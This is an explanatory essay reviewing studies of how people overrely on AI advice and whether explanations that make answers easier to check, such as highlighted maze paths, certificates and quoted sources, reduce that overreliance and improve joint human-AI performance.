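# Explanations that make AI answers easier to check: their effect on overreliance and joint performance

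## AI advice, overreliance and the failure of ordinary explanations

In an AI-advised decision, an AI recommends an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a person gives the final answer. For example, a dermatologist might look at a model's classification of a skin lesion before making the diagnosis, or a judge might read a computed risk score before ruling on bail. The person remains accountable for the outcome, as legal and ethical rules often require, and is expected to catch at least some of the AI's mistakes.

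A traveller asks an AI assistant whether a train ticket is refundable. The assistant says it is and gives two sentences of reasons. The traveller either accepts the answer and cancels the trip, or rejects it and keeps the ticket. Anything the assistant shows in support of its answer counts as an explanation, even if it has little to do with how the model reached that answer. Opening the fare conditions to check the answer is verification, and the time and mental effort this takes are the verification cost.

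### The four outcomes

The assistant's answer may be right or wrong, and the traveller may accept or reject it.

| | The person accepts the answer | The person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer is right | Correct decision: the traveller cancels and gets the money back | Underreliance: the traveller keeps a ticket that the railway would have refunded |
| The AI's answer is wrong | Overreliance: the traveller cancels and loses the fare | The AI's error does no harm: the traveller keeps the ticket |

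Overreliance means accepting wrong AI answers, and its rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Underreliance means rejecting right ones. People can avoid underreliance by accepting every answer, or overreliance by ignoring the AI, so neither rate alone measures good judgement. Measuring judgement requires discrimination, which is how much more often people accept right answers than wrong ones. Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones discriminates by 30 percentage points. If an explanation raises those figures to 95% and 65%, the person accepts more answers, but the difference is still 30 points and they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

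Rejecting a wrong answer also helps only if the person then finds the right one. That is automatic in a yes-or-no question, but in a test question with four options the person still has to choose among the other three.

The most demanding standard for a person working with an AI is complementary performance, which means that the pair does better than either would alone. If the pair does better than the person but worse than the AI, using the AI's answers alone would have been more accurate, though there may be legal or moral reasons to keep the person involved.

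Overreliance is hard to measure from final answers alone, because a traveller who already believed the ticket was refundable might never read the assistant's answer and still be counted as overreliant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) therefore favours designs in which people answer both before and after seeing the advice, so that researchers can count who changed their mind and in which direction. By this kind of count, people appear to reject good advice as well as follow bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's own view, people adopted its answer in about 34% of cases where it was right and gave up their own correct answer in about 20% of cases where it was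 wrong, a small difference.

### What an explanation can look like

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) recounts how designers of early decision aids assumed that people would weigh a recommendation and follow it when it was sound. Instead, many people ignored the recommendations or followed them blindly. Explanations were introduced as a remedy, on the theory that people would know when to trust a model if they could see how and why it had reached its output.

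Feature importance gives each input a weight in the model's output. For a loan application, it might show that income pushed the prediction up and recent debts pulled it down. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, get these weights by fitting a simpler model to the inputs and outputs of the original. The weights were meant to help people notice when a model relied on something irrelevant or absurd. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites a case in which medical experts became suspicious of a model because its weights implied that a history of asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia.

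Highlighted words show feature importance in a text, and heatmaps do the same for images. If a model has classified a restaurant review as positive and the highlights all fall on the polite opening, the reader can see that the complaint at the end did not affect the classification. Other explanations use similar examples, which are past cases with known answers. If these hardly resemble the present case, the person has reason to doubt the model's answer.

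A written rationale is an argument in ordinary language for the recommended answer, and a reader might find any gap in it. A reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer, gives the reader more places to look, since a mistake in any step should be visible there. A trace also resembles a record of how the model reached its answer. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes the process that produced the answer, and neither rationales nor traces are guaranteed to be very faithful.

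All of these assume that a wrong answer will come with an explanation that looks wrong, and that the person will look closely enough to notice. Miller cites several studies that cast doubt on the second assumption. In these studies, most participants did not engage with the explanations, and some of those who did became overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information.

### An experiment with an evenly matched AI

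By 2020, several studies had reported that people made more accurate decisions when the AI explained its answers. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of these studies and found no complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together were never more accurate than the better of the two alone. In a typical study, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. In a task on the nutritional content of food, the figures were 46%, 75% and 74%.

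Gains under such conditions are hard to interpret. Someone in the hotel-review study who accepted every recommendation would have scored 87%. An explanation could therefore have raised people's accuracy simply by making them more compliant, or by helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, and the joint score cannot separate the two effects. Participants also had little to contribute, since people who perform near chance can rarely correct the AI.

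Bansal and colleagues removed the ambiguity by matching the AI's accuracy to people's. They chose three tasks that need no special training: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Pilot participants working alone scored 87%, 85% and 67%. The researchers then picked 50 beer reviews, 50 book reviews and 20 LSAT questions on which their language models scored 84%, 84% and 65%. When accuracy is this close, people gain almost nothing by accepting every AI answer, and a person and an AI can do well together only if each corrects some of the other's errors.

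The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, of whom about 100 per condition passed the screening and finished. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right. To encourage effort on the reviews, the researchers offered a bonus that started at 90% accuracy. Participants could not earn it by simply copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score (the percentage chance that the AI was right), without an explanation. The remaining groups also saw one of three types of explanation. The first supported only the recommended answer, and the second supported the two most likely answers. The third, an adaptive version, supported only the recommended answer when the AI's confidence was high and the two most likely answers when it was low. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted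 words chosen by LIME, and one further group saw adaptive highlights that a member of the research team had picked by hand. For the LSAT questions, no automated method of the time could produce a sensible rationale, so the team condensed the explanations in a preparation book to two sentences at most. Because the book explained only correct answers, the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same tone and at the same length.

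Every assisted group achieved complementary performance, meaning it was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone reached 82% and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%. The same display raised accuracy over that of unassisted people by a relative 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on LSAT questions. No version of the explanations did significantly better than this display on any of the three tasks. Beer-review participants who also saw highlights for the recommended answer scored 88%, and the difference from 89% could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Handpicked highlights did no better than automatic ones.

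The average was flat because explanations had two opposing effects. Explaining the AI's recommended answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right, but it lowered their accuracy on beer reviews and LSAT questions when the AI was wrong. A review is either positive or negative, so anyone who classified one correctly when the AI was wrong must have rejected the AI's answer. The drop in accuracy on beer reviews therefore shows a rise in overreliance. People accepted more of the AI's answers, with little regard to whether they were correct. On book reviews, however, explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy on the AI's errors by 5% compared with showing the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious to people, and that participants who saw the AI make them learned to discount its advice.

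The adaptive version shows why a confidence score alone was hard to beat. On each set of 50 reviews the AI made eight errors, seven of them in the half where its confidence was below the median, so participants could tell roughly where to be careful from the percentage alone. Showing both sides in the lower-confidence half made people agree with the AI less often than showing one side, as intended, but they still had to judge the review correctly themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

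Participants' written comments afterwards were consistent with these results. In a coded sample, 138 people (42%) mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 (5%) described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 used the highlights to skim the text faster. On beer reviews, 70% of participants shown handpicked adaptive highlights called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those shown only a confidence score, but they were no more accurate.

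The LSAT result should be interpreted with care because a competent writer had argued for right and wrong answers in the same style. By design, this largely removed the difference in quality that might have exposed an error, making it a hard test for rationales. People who read a fluent language model's answers today face a similar problem, since its arguments for wrong answers can be as smooth as those for right ones.

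### Automation bias with explanations attached

Psychologists studied a form of overreliance in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. They call it automation bias, which means favouring an automated recommendation over one's own judgement even when better, contradictory information is available. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, examined whether explanations would reduce it. They designed several forms of explanation based on cognitive principles and tested them in a version of Coloured Trails, a board game used to study decision making, and in a simulated radiology task. According to a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, the two experiments had 296 and 424 participants and compared local explanations, which concern a single recommendation, with global ones,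 which describe how the system works in general.

The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. People who received them finished sooner and often decided more accurately, without finding the task any more or less taxing, but Vered and colleagues call these benefits highly dependent on context. Accuracy could improve without bias falling if the explanations mainly helped people accept correct recommendations, which is the pattern in Bansal's data too. According to Romeo and Conti's account of the study, Vered and colleagues argued that explanations can strengthen unwarranted trust because people may take them as an endorsement of the system instead of examining them.

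Expertise and motivation probably do matter, and much of this evidence comes from people with little at stake, but neither reliably prevents overreliance. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four had used domain experts on tasks from their own work. But in a study of physicians reading chest X-rays, described by the Radiological Society of North America, diagnostic accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones when the AI's advice was correct, and 23.6% and 26.1% when it was incorrect. Both radiologists and other doctors tended to trust the AI's diagnosis sooner when they had a local explanation, whether or not the diagnosis was right. These figures include no group without explanations, but Berger and colleagues' data on dermatologists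 do, and there explained advice did no better than unexplained advice.

Changing the style of explanation has not reliably reduced overreliance. Casolin and colleagues gave 274 participants AI advice alone or with feature-based explanations, similar examples, or both. None of the explanations improved reliance, and those with examples were associated with more acceptance of wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to understand. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), written explanations produced significant overreliance, though less when the reader also saw a heatmap.

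Some explanations do help greatly. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), domain experts used an AI on real tasks from their own fields, either with heatmaps or without any explanation. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate of experts with heatmaps was a fifth of that of experts without them. One plausible reason is that a heatmap directs an expert to a spot where a quick second look can show whether the AI is right, whereas a highlighted adjective in a review seldom does.

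The traveller's case shows the same contrast. The assistant could explain in two fluent sentences why the ticket is refundable, or it could quote the relevant line of the fare conditions. Both are explanations, but the quoted line, if it is genuine and applies to this ticket, lets the traveller find out in seconds whether the assistant is right. Which explanations would let people check answers this easily, for which tasks, and would people then check them?

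## The cost of checking and the decision to check

The traveller who wants to know about the ticket could read all the fare conditions and work out the answer without the assistant, check the assistant's answer, or accept it without checking and cancel the trip. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people pick whichever option offers the best balance of effort and expected reward. On this view, most explanations have failed to reduce overreliance because they did not make checking much easier than doing the task.

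The argument borrows from behavioural economics, which holds that people weigh mental effort against its expected benefit, though not necessarily consciously, and make the effort only when they expect enough in return. Other researchers had attributed overreliance to cognitive biases, suggesting that an explanation might anchor people to the AI's answer or raise their trust just by being there. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that people do sometimes look hard at what a machine offers them. Few people would use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss, for example, because an unprofessional message could harm them.

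### When checking pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues state their account in words, but it fits into a simple inequality. Let B be what a right final answer is worth to the person, and p the chance that the AI is right. Let q be the chance that the final answer is right if the person checks, and c the cost of checking, including the work of finding another answer when the AI's turns out to be wrong. Accepting the answer unchecked is worth pB on average, and checking is worth qB − c. Checking is therefore the better choice when

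(q − p) × B > c

The left side is what the person stands to gain from catching errors. Solving the task alone is worth sB − d, where s is the chance of getting it right and d is the effort. The person will do that if it is worth more than either of the other two options.

In an example with invented numbers, a right answer to a hard maze pays 100 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time, so accepting its answer is worth 80 cents on average. Solving the maze alone succeeds 95% of the time but takes effort that the person values at 40 cents, which leaves 55 cents. If the AI draws its path on the maze, the person can check the path by following it with a finger, which takes 5 cents of effort. One time in five the path is illegal and the person has to solve the maze after all, which adds 8 cents of effort on average. Checking raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 99%, which is worth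 19 cents, and takes 13 cents of effort in total, so it is worthwhile. The table shows how the best option depends on the effort, the reward and the difficulty of the maze.

| Invented case | Accept unchecked | Check | Solve alone | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, drawn path (5 cents to follow) | 80 | 86 | 55 | Check |
| Hard maze, written directions (25 cents to follow) | 80 | 66 | 55 | Accept |
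| Hard maze, written directions, reward of 300 cents | 240 | 264 | 245 | Check |
| Easy maze (3 cents to solve, never wrong), drawn path (2 cents to follow) | 80 | 97.4 | 97 | Check, but solving is as good |

The explanation makes little difference on the easy maze, because a person would solve the maze and catch the error without it. It makes a large difference on the hard maze, but only if using it takes little effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

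The inequality also implies that overreliance can be sensible. If the AI in the first row were right 98% of the time, checking would gain about 2 cents and cost about 6, so the person would do best to accept every answer. Their rate of overreliance would then be 100%, because they would accept every wrong answer. Whether that is a problem depends on whose reward B is. A crowd worker loses a few cents from a wrong answer, but a patient or a defendant may lose much more than the person who made the decision.

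In practice, p is the person's own estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. An explanation that makes the AI seem more competent raises p and makes checking look less worthwhile, even if the AI is no more accurate.

### The maze experiments

To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues needed a task that required no special knowledge and whose difficulty they could vary while keeping the rest the same. They chose mazes with one starting point and four exits, and asked participants which exit the start led to. With four options, someone guessing at random agrees with a wrong AI answer only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in a yes-or-no task. Easy mazes were 10x10 grids, medium ones 25x25 and hard ones 50x50. Six crowd workers first tried the mazes without help. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard maze only if at least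 one of them failed.

In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so the researchers set the simulated AI to be right on exactly 80% of the mazes, which meant that copying it brought no advantage. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit. The path stayed within the corridors if the exit was right and crossed a wall if it was wrong, so a path that crossed no walls proved that the exit was right.

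Participants first practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. They got no such feedback in the main part. Those with easy and medium mazes did 30 of them, six with a wrong AI answer, and those with hard mazes did 15. The researchers tried to keep trust constant by giving the AI no name, calling its answers suggestions and not revealing its accuracy.

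The five studies had 731 participants in total. In Study 1, 340 people saw the AI's answer either alone or with the highlighted path. Without the path, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The path reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones. The researchers had expected no effect on easy mazes but had predicted one on medium mazes, which they suggest were still not hard enough.

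Their tables give the effects as model estimates, which are hard to picture. An earlier workshop paper about the same experiment, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), lists coefficients that can be converted into approximate rates for a typical participant and maze. By this conversion, people accepted about 67% of wrong answers on hard mazes without the path and 27% with it. On medium mazes the rates were about 20% and 9%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.70), and on easy mazes they were below 1% in both groups. (The appendix labels the medium mazes "hard" in this calculation, but the hypotheses it tests there concern easy and medium mazes.) The raw averages may differ somewhat, but the path could not help on easy mazes because people accepted almost no wrong answers there even without it.

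Study 2 made the explanation harder to use. Another 170 people received the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", and the researchers compared them with the 170 people from Study 1 who had seen the highlighted path. People with written directions accepted more wrong answers on both medium and hard mazes. Compared with no explanation, the directions neither reduced nor increased overreliance, whereas the highlighted words in Bansal's beer reviews made people more willing to accept wrong answers. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an account of the research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, compares the effort of following the directions to that of solving the maze.

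Study 3 tested whether overreliance would disappear if the error were obvious enough. It used only hard mazes and combined 255 participants from the earlier studies with 31 new ones. The highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall for 16 of the new participants, and continued beyond the wall in blue for the other 15. The 15 who saw the blue section accepted no wrong answers. Those whose path stopped at the wall accepted fewer wrong answers than people with written directions or no explanation, but not clearly fewer than people with the ordinary highlighted path.

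The 0% result suggests that people do not knowingly accept a wrong answer, at least when they gain nothing by it. However, the study was exploratory, and with only 15 people, a true rate of several per cent could easily have produced no acceptances. The design also has limited practical use as it stands, because a system has to detect the illegal move to colour the illegal section blue, and a system that can do so might as well withhold the answer.

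Study 4 varied the reward. Each of 114 new participants did half of the hard mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per right answer and half for $0.50. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher, as the account predicts. Half of the participants also had the highlighted path, which again reduced overreliance. By the model's estimates, the path's effect was more than twice that of the fifty-fold increase in the bonus. This is encouraging for designers, who can usually change an explanation more easily than they can change what people have at stake.

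Study 5 measured how much people valued explanations by adapting cognitive effort discounting, a method for finding how much pay a person will give up to avoid a more demanding task. After some practice, each of 76 new participants chose five times between a maze with the AI's answer alone for 100 credits and a maze with the answer and an explanation for fewer credits, starting at 50. The credits offered with the explanation were supposed to fall each time a participant chose it and rise each time they declined it, until both options seemed equally good. The value of the explanation was 100 credits minus the final offer.

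Half the participants worked on easy and medium mazes, and valued the highlighted path at about 10 credits on easy mazes and 27 on medium ones, according to the coefficients in the workshop paper. The other half worked only on medium mazes, and valued the highlighted path at about 25 credits and written directions at about 7. In the main paper, the two differences are 17 credits (95% credible interval 5 to 29) and 19 credits (10 to 28). People thus valued explanations more when the task was harder and when the explanation was easier to use, the same conditions that favoured lower overreliance in the earlier studies.

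The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth ten cents on medium mazes and five cents on easy ones. The paper's formula also does not quite match its description of the method. If a participant chose the explanation twice in a row, the formula would lower the explanation's price from 50 to 25 and then raise it to 37.5. The order of the values is therefore more trustworthy than their exact amounts.

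### How far the results reach

Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong explanation in these experiments contained a visible flaw, because poor explanations would have made it hard to isolate the effect of the effort required for checking. But a language model can produce an argument for a wrong answer that contains no obvious mistake, or contains a mistake that only an expert would recognise. Such an argument may be hard to check even if it is easy to read. The researchers raise a related concern about feature importance, which may give people a rough idea of what influenced a model without showing whether its answer is true.

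The evidence on joint performance is also weaker than the evidence on overreliance. People with the highlighted path got more hard mazes right than people without it, but this analysis was exploratory. The researchers did not report separately how often people accepted right answers. The increase in accuracy suggests that the path did not lead many people to reject right answers. There is little reason to expect that in a maze, because an unbroken path confirms a correct exit as clearly as a wall across the path rules out a wrong one.

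Mazes are also unlike most work. The participants were crowd workers with little at stake, and some of them enjoyed the task. Even small changes to the interface, such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name, affected the results of pilot studies. The time and effort needed for checking may be quite different for professionals. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations of individual predictions and instead asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. In terms of the inequality, they wanted a better estimate of p because c was too high.

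The team had begun with a more ordinary task. In two earlier studies, people answered questions about Wikipedia text, one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one. The explanation highlighted the model's answer in the text. The researchers saw no large effects and stopped both studies early. They concluded that the hard version was too easy, because people could skim five paragraphs for the relevant words. Participants' comments support this. Among those who had the hard version without highlights, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched.

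This is a plausible reason, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. The same is true of their interpretation of Bansal's experiment, where they suggest that the reviews were too easy to need an explanation and the rationales for the LSAT questions were too hard to use. If researchers can always explain a failed experiment by saying that the task was too easy or the explanation too difficult, no failure can count against the account. In a stricter test outside mazes, researchers would first measure how long people take to solve a task and to check an answer with each explanation, then use those times to predict where overreliance will decrease.

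Later work on explanation style is compatible with the account but does not provide that test. Casolin and colleagues asked people to identify birds in photographs, with reference pictures of every species available, and took the same precautions about trust as the maze studies. The AI was right in 7 of 12 cases. Participants answered before and after seeing its advice, and the table shows how often they changed their answers.

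| Advice shown with | Switched to the AI's right answer after starting wrong | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41% | 11% | 30 points |
| Feature importance | 33% | 16% | 17 points |
| Similar examples | 49% | 21% | 28 points |
| Both | 50% | 27% | 23 points |

One likely reason no explanation increased the difference is that none saved participants any work. They could already compare the bird with the reference pictures, and neither a heatmap nor two more bird photographs without species names made that comparison quicker. Casolin and colleagues also report that the effects of explanation style varied with image difficulty and people's ability, and they cite evidence that people will wait longer for AI advice when a task is harder. Difficulty therefore seems to matter outside mazes, though not always in a way that makes explanations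 useful.

### Making people think harder

A designer can try to make people think more before they accept an answer, rather than make the answer easier to check. A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors have used them to reduce diagnostic errors, for example by going through a checklist or pausing before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely examine each explanation, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how competent it is.

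The 199 participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from about ten more. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient and recommended replacing another one. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, along with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four possible replacements. An attentive participant could notice that an ingredient, such as bread, was missing from the list.

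Each participant worked with two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. One design had no AI. Others showed the explained advice immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. The rest used one of three forcing functions: participants had to click a button to see the advice, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. In the designs with AI, the advice was wrong on three of the 12 questions.

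The table shows results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove. Buçinca and colleagues do not report accuracy on the questions where the AI was right, but it can be estimated from their other figures. With AI advice, answering those questions correctly means accepting the AI's answer.

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
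| No AI | about 40% | 49% | n/a |
| Advice shown immediately | about 72% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing functions | about 67% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, while acceptance of right answers fell by only about 5 points, so discrimination rose from about 8 points to about 19. Yet overall, people chose the right ingredient about equally often, 57% of the time with forcing functions and 56% without. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so the small loss when the AI was right offset the larger gain when it was wrong.

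Even with forcing functions, people did much worse than people without AI on the cases the AI got wrong. The improvement was also smaller for the complete decision, which included the replacement ingredient. Overreliance on the complete decision was 30% with immediate advice and 26% with forcing functions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Participants also found forcing functions more complex, and across the whole experiment, people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The benefits depended partly on need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People high and low in this trait both got better at identifying the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those high in it improved significantly on the complete decision, from 2% to 11% correct.

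Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by making it take more time or effort to rely on the AI. A 30-second wait, for instance, removes much of the time saved by accepting the answer, and someone who has already made their own decision has done the work that accepting the answer would have spared them. A highlighted maze path instead reduces the effort of checking. A forcing function adds time or effort to every decision, including those where the AI is right. It also gives people no new way to find an error, so it can help only those who are able to recognise the error once they think about it.

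This may be why forcing functions have not worked everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, reports that in an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. A person can't settle whether a patient will become violent by looking at the case again.

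The kind of thinking an intervention prompts also seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested forcing functions in AI-assisted writing, where people reviewed a plan and a draft that might contain errors. It counted missed errors as overreliance and unnecessary corrections or doubts as underreliance. People whose forcing function concerned the plan's assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether there was an error. Next came people who had both this function and a "what if" function, then those with no forcing function, and last those with only the "what if" function. Not all of these differences remained significant after statistical correction, but they don't support the idea that more prompting is always better.

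### Showing part of the solution

A partial explanation combines the two approaches. It gives people some help with checking but leaves a gap for them to fill, which is meant to keep them engaged. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network in which each link has a length. In the second, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. In both, the AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

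Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the main obstacle were a lack of engagement, partial explanations should have worked better, because they demanded more thought. The result fits the cost-benefit account better, because a full explanation leaves less work for the person checking. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations, so making checking easier did not remove differences in motivation.

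These findings concern wrong suggestions, and people who overrely less could still reject more right ones. An incomplete explanation might well have that effect, since people may take the missing part as a reason for doubt. In the shortest-path task, even a complete path leaves part of the checking to the person, who can confirm its length by adding up the numbers along it but still has to check that every other path is longer.

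## What lets an explanation settle whether an answer is right

A drawn path can confirm where a maze leads but not that a route through a graph is the shortest, so something other than format must decide whether an explanation can settle an answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed a general account of what that is. Their argument has three premises:

1. An explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer.
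2. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which usually does not let anyone verify it.
3. Most tasks allow no cheap verification, whatever the AI shows.

If all three are true, explanations will rarely produce complementary performance, and more accurate descriptions of a model's workings will not change that.

Fok and Weld give the example of a maze in which the question is whether any path connects the entrance to the exit. If the AI draws a path, a person can check it and only has to solve the maze when the drawn path doesn't settle the question. The person and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. Fok and Weld also count faster or cheaper decisions as better performance.

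This argument covers only single decisions. An engineer debugging a model or an auditor looking for bias may well need to know how the model works, and many explanation methods were designed for such people. Research on these methods still concentrates on the model. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users.

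### Certificates

Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to a certificate, which in the theory of computation is a piece of information that lets a checker confirm a "yes" answer quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has such a certificate. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete, every known method of finding a solution can take a number of steps that grows exponentially.

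Their example is graph colouring. Given a set of points, some joined by lines, the task is to colour each point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. With 30 points there are 3³⁰ possible colourings, or about 206 trillion. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but the work still grows very fast as points are added. Checking a finished colouring, however, takes only one comparison per line, so a graph with 60 lines needs 60 comparisons.

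If the graph has no valid colouring, every proposed colouring will contain a line with the same colour at both ends. A careful checker therefore can't be fooled by a certificate of this kind, as they could be by an argument that merely sounds convincing. The checker doesn't need to know who produced the colouring, how they found it or how often they are right.

The comparison with mazes is loose. Mazes are hard for a person with a pencil, who may have to explore many dead ends, but they are not hard in the formal sense, because a computer can solve one in time roughly proportional to the number of squares. A colouring with a million lines, on the other hand, is easy for a computer to check but impractical for a person. Whether an explanation works as a certificate for people therefore depends on how much effort they need to check it.

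### What a path can prove

A flaw in a certificate often doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. In a maze, a path that crosses no walls proves that the exit can be reached, but a path through a wall proves only that this route fails, and another may work. In the maze experiments, a path through a wall always meant a wrong exit because the researchers had designed the paths that way. A real system could choose the right exit and draw a faulty route to it.

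Sometimes a different explanation can settle a "no" answer. In a flat maze, an exit is out of reach exactly when an unbroken line of wall separates it from the start, so an AI that answers "no path exists" could highlight that wall. For graph colouring, nobody knows how to give a short proof for every graph that has no valid colouring, and most computer scientists doubt that it can be done. A person who can check every "yes" from its explanation may therefore still have no quick way to check a "no".

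A small change to the question can also make the same explanation useless for checking the answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the one nearest the start. The AI recommends exit A and draws a path to it of, say, 40 squares. The path proves that A is at most 40 squares away, but doesn't show how far away B and C are. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not produce complementary performance and that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would, but they tested neither prediction.

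The second prediction holds only if the person can tell that each path shown is the shortest route to its exit. If the three paths are 40, 55 and 60 squares long, a person can confirm that each is legal and compare their lengths. That settles the question in a maze without loops, where there is only one route to each exit. But if the maze has loops, the drawn path doesn't show whether 55 squares is the shortest way to B. The AI may have missed a route of 35 squares, and the person would have to search for it.

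Partial verification can be useful. Fok and Weld suggest that a path covering 90% of the way to the exit might still save a person enough work to improve the joint result. The experiment in which partial explanations reduced overreliance gives this some support.

### The same highlights on two tasks

How much a text highlight helps someone check an answer depends on the question. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person asks where Albert Einstein was born, the AI answers "Ulm", and a highlighted passage from a trusted source states that he was born there. The person can confirm the answer by reading one sentence. In the other example, the AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive. The review opens by praising the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible.

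Even if highlights on the early praise accurately show what influenced the model, the reader can't tell from them whether the review is positive, because that depends on how the praise weighs against everything else, including the words the model ignored. The reader still has to read the whole review, which is the original task. By contrast, a reader can check Einstein's birthplace from the passage that states it, without reading the rest of the article, if the source is reliable.

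An explanation can fail to settle whether an answer is right even when the task concerns facts. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, cites earlier findings that highlighted words and similar examples do little to help people judge whether a claim is true, and can lead them to rely on advice that is demonstrably wrong. Highlighting shows which words led a model to flag a claim as suspect, but it doesn't give people a passage that confirms or contradicts the claim.

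### Credible errors, lucky answers and chance

An explanation that can't prove an answer right might still expose a bad one. In Fok and Weld's example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung, which gives a doctor good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But they also describe two common situations in which this fails.

In the first case, the answer is plausible but wrong. The model's reason for it looks sensible, as with the praise in the film review, so nothing in the explanation alarms the reader. Fok and Weld believe this is why explanations rarely expose an error clearly.

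In the second, the answer is right for the wrong reason. The patient whose scan has a stray mark outside the lung may have cancer anyway. A doctor who rejects the diagnosis because the explanation is bad then rejects a correct answer, which is underreliance. A more careful doctor will realise that the diagnosis could still be right, but then has to examine the scan from scratch, so the AI has saved no time.

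Many decisions also depend on events that have not happened yet. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend, and neither can the AI. Age and past convictions may be correlated with reoffending, but two people with identical records can behave differently. Fok and Weld make the same point with two identical loan applications. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. No explanation based on the applications could have shown which borrower would default.

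A person in this position can still check other things, such as whether the AI read the record correctly or whether its risk estimate matches past data. These checks may prevent some mistakes, but they can't verify the outcome. It also becomes unclear what counts as overreliance, because someone who accepts sound advice may be unlucky. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by strategy. In their view, a person relies appropriately if they accept the AI's advice when the AI can be expected to do better than they would, whatever the outcome.

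### Faithful and checkable explanations

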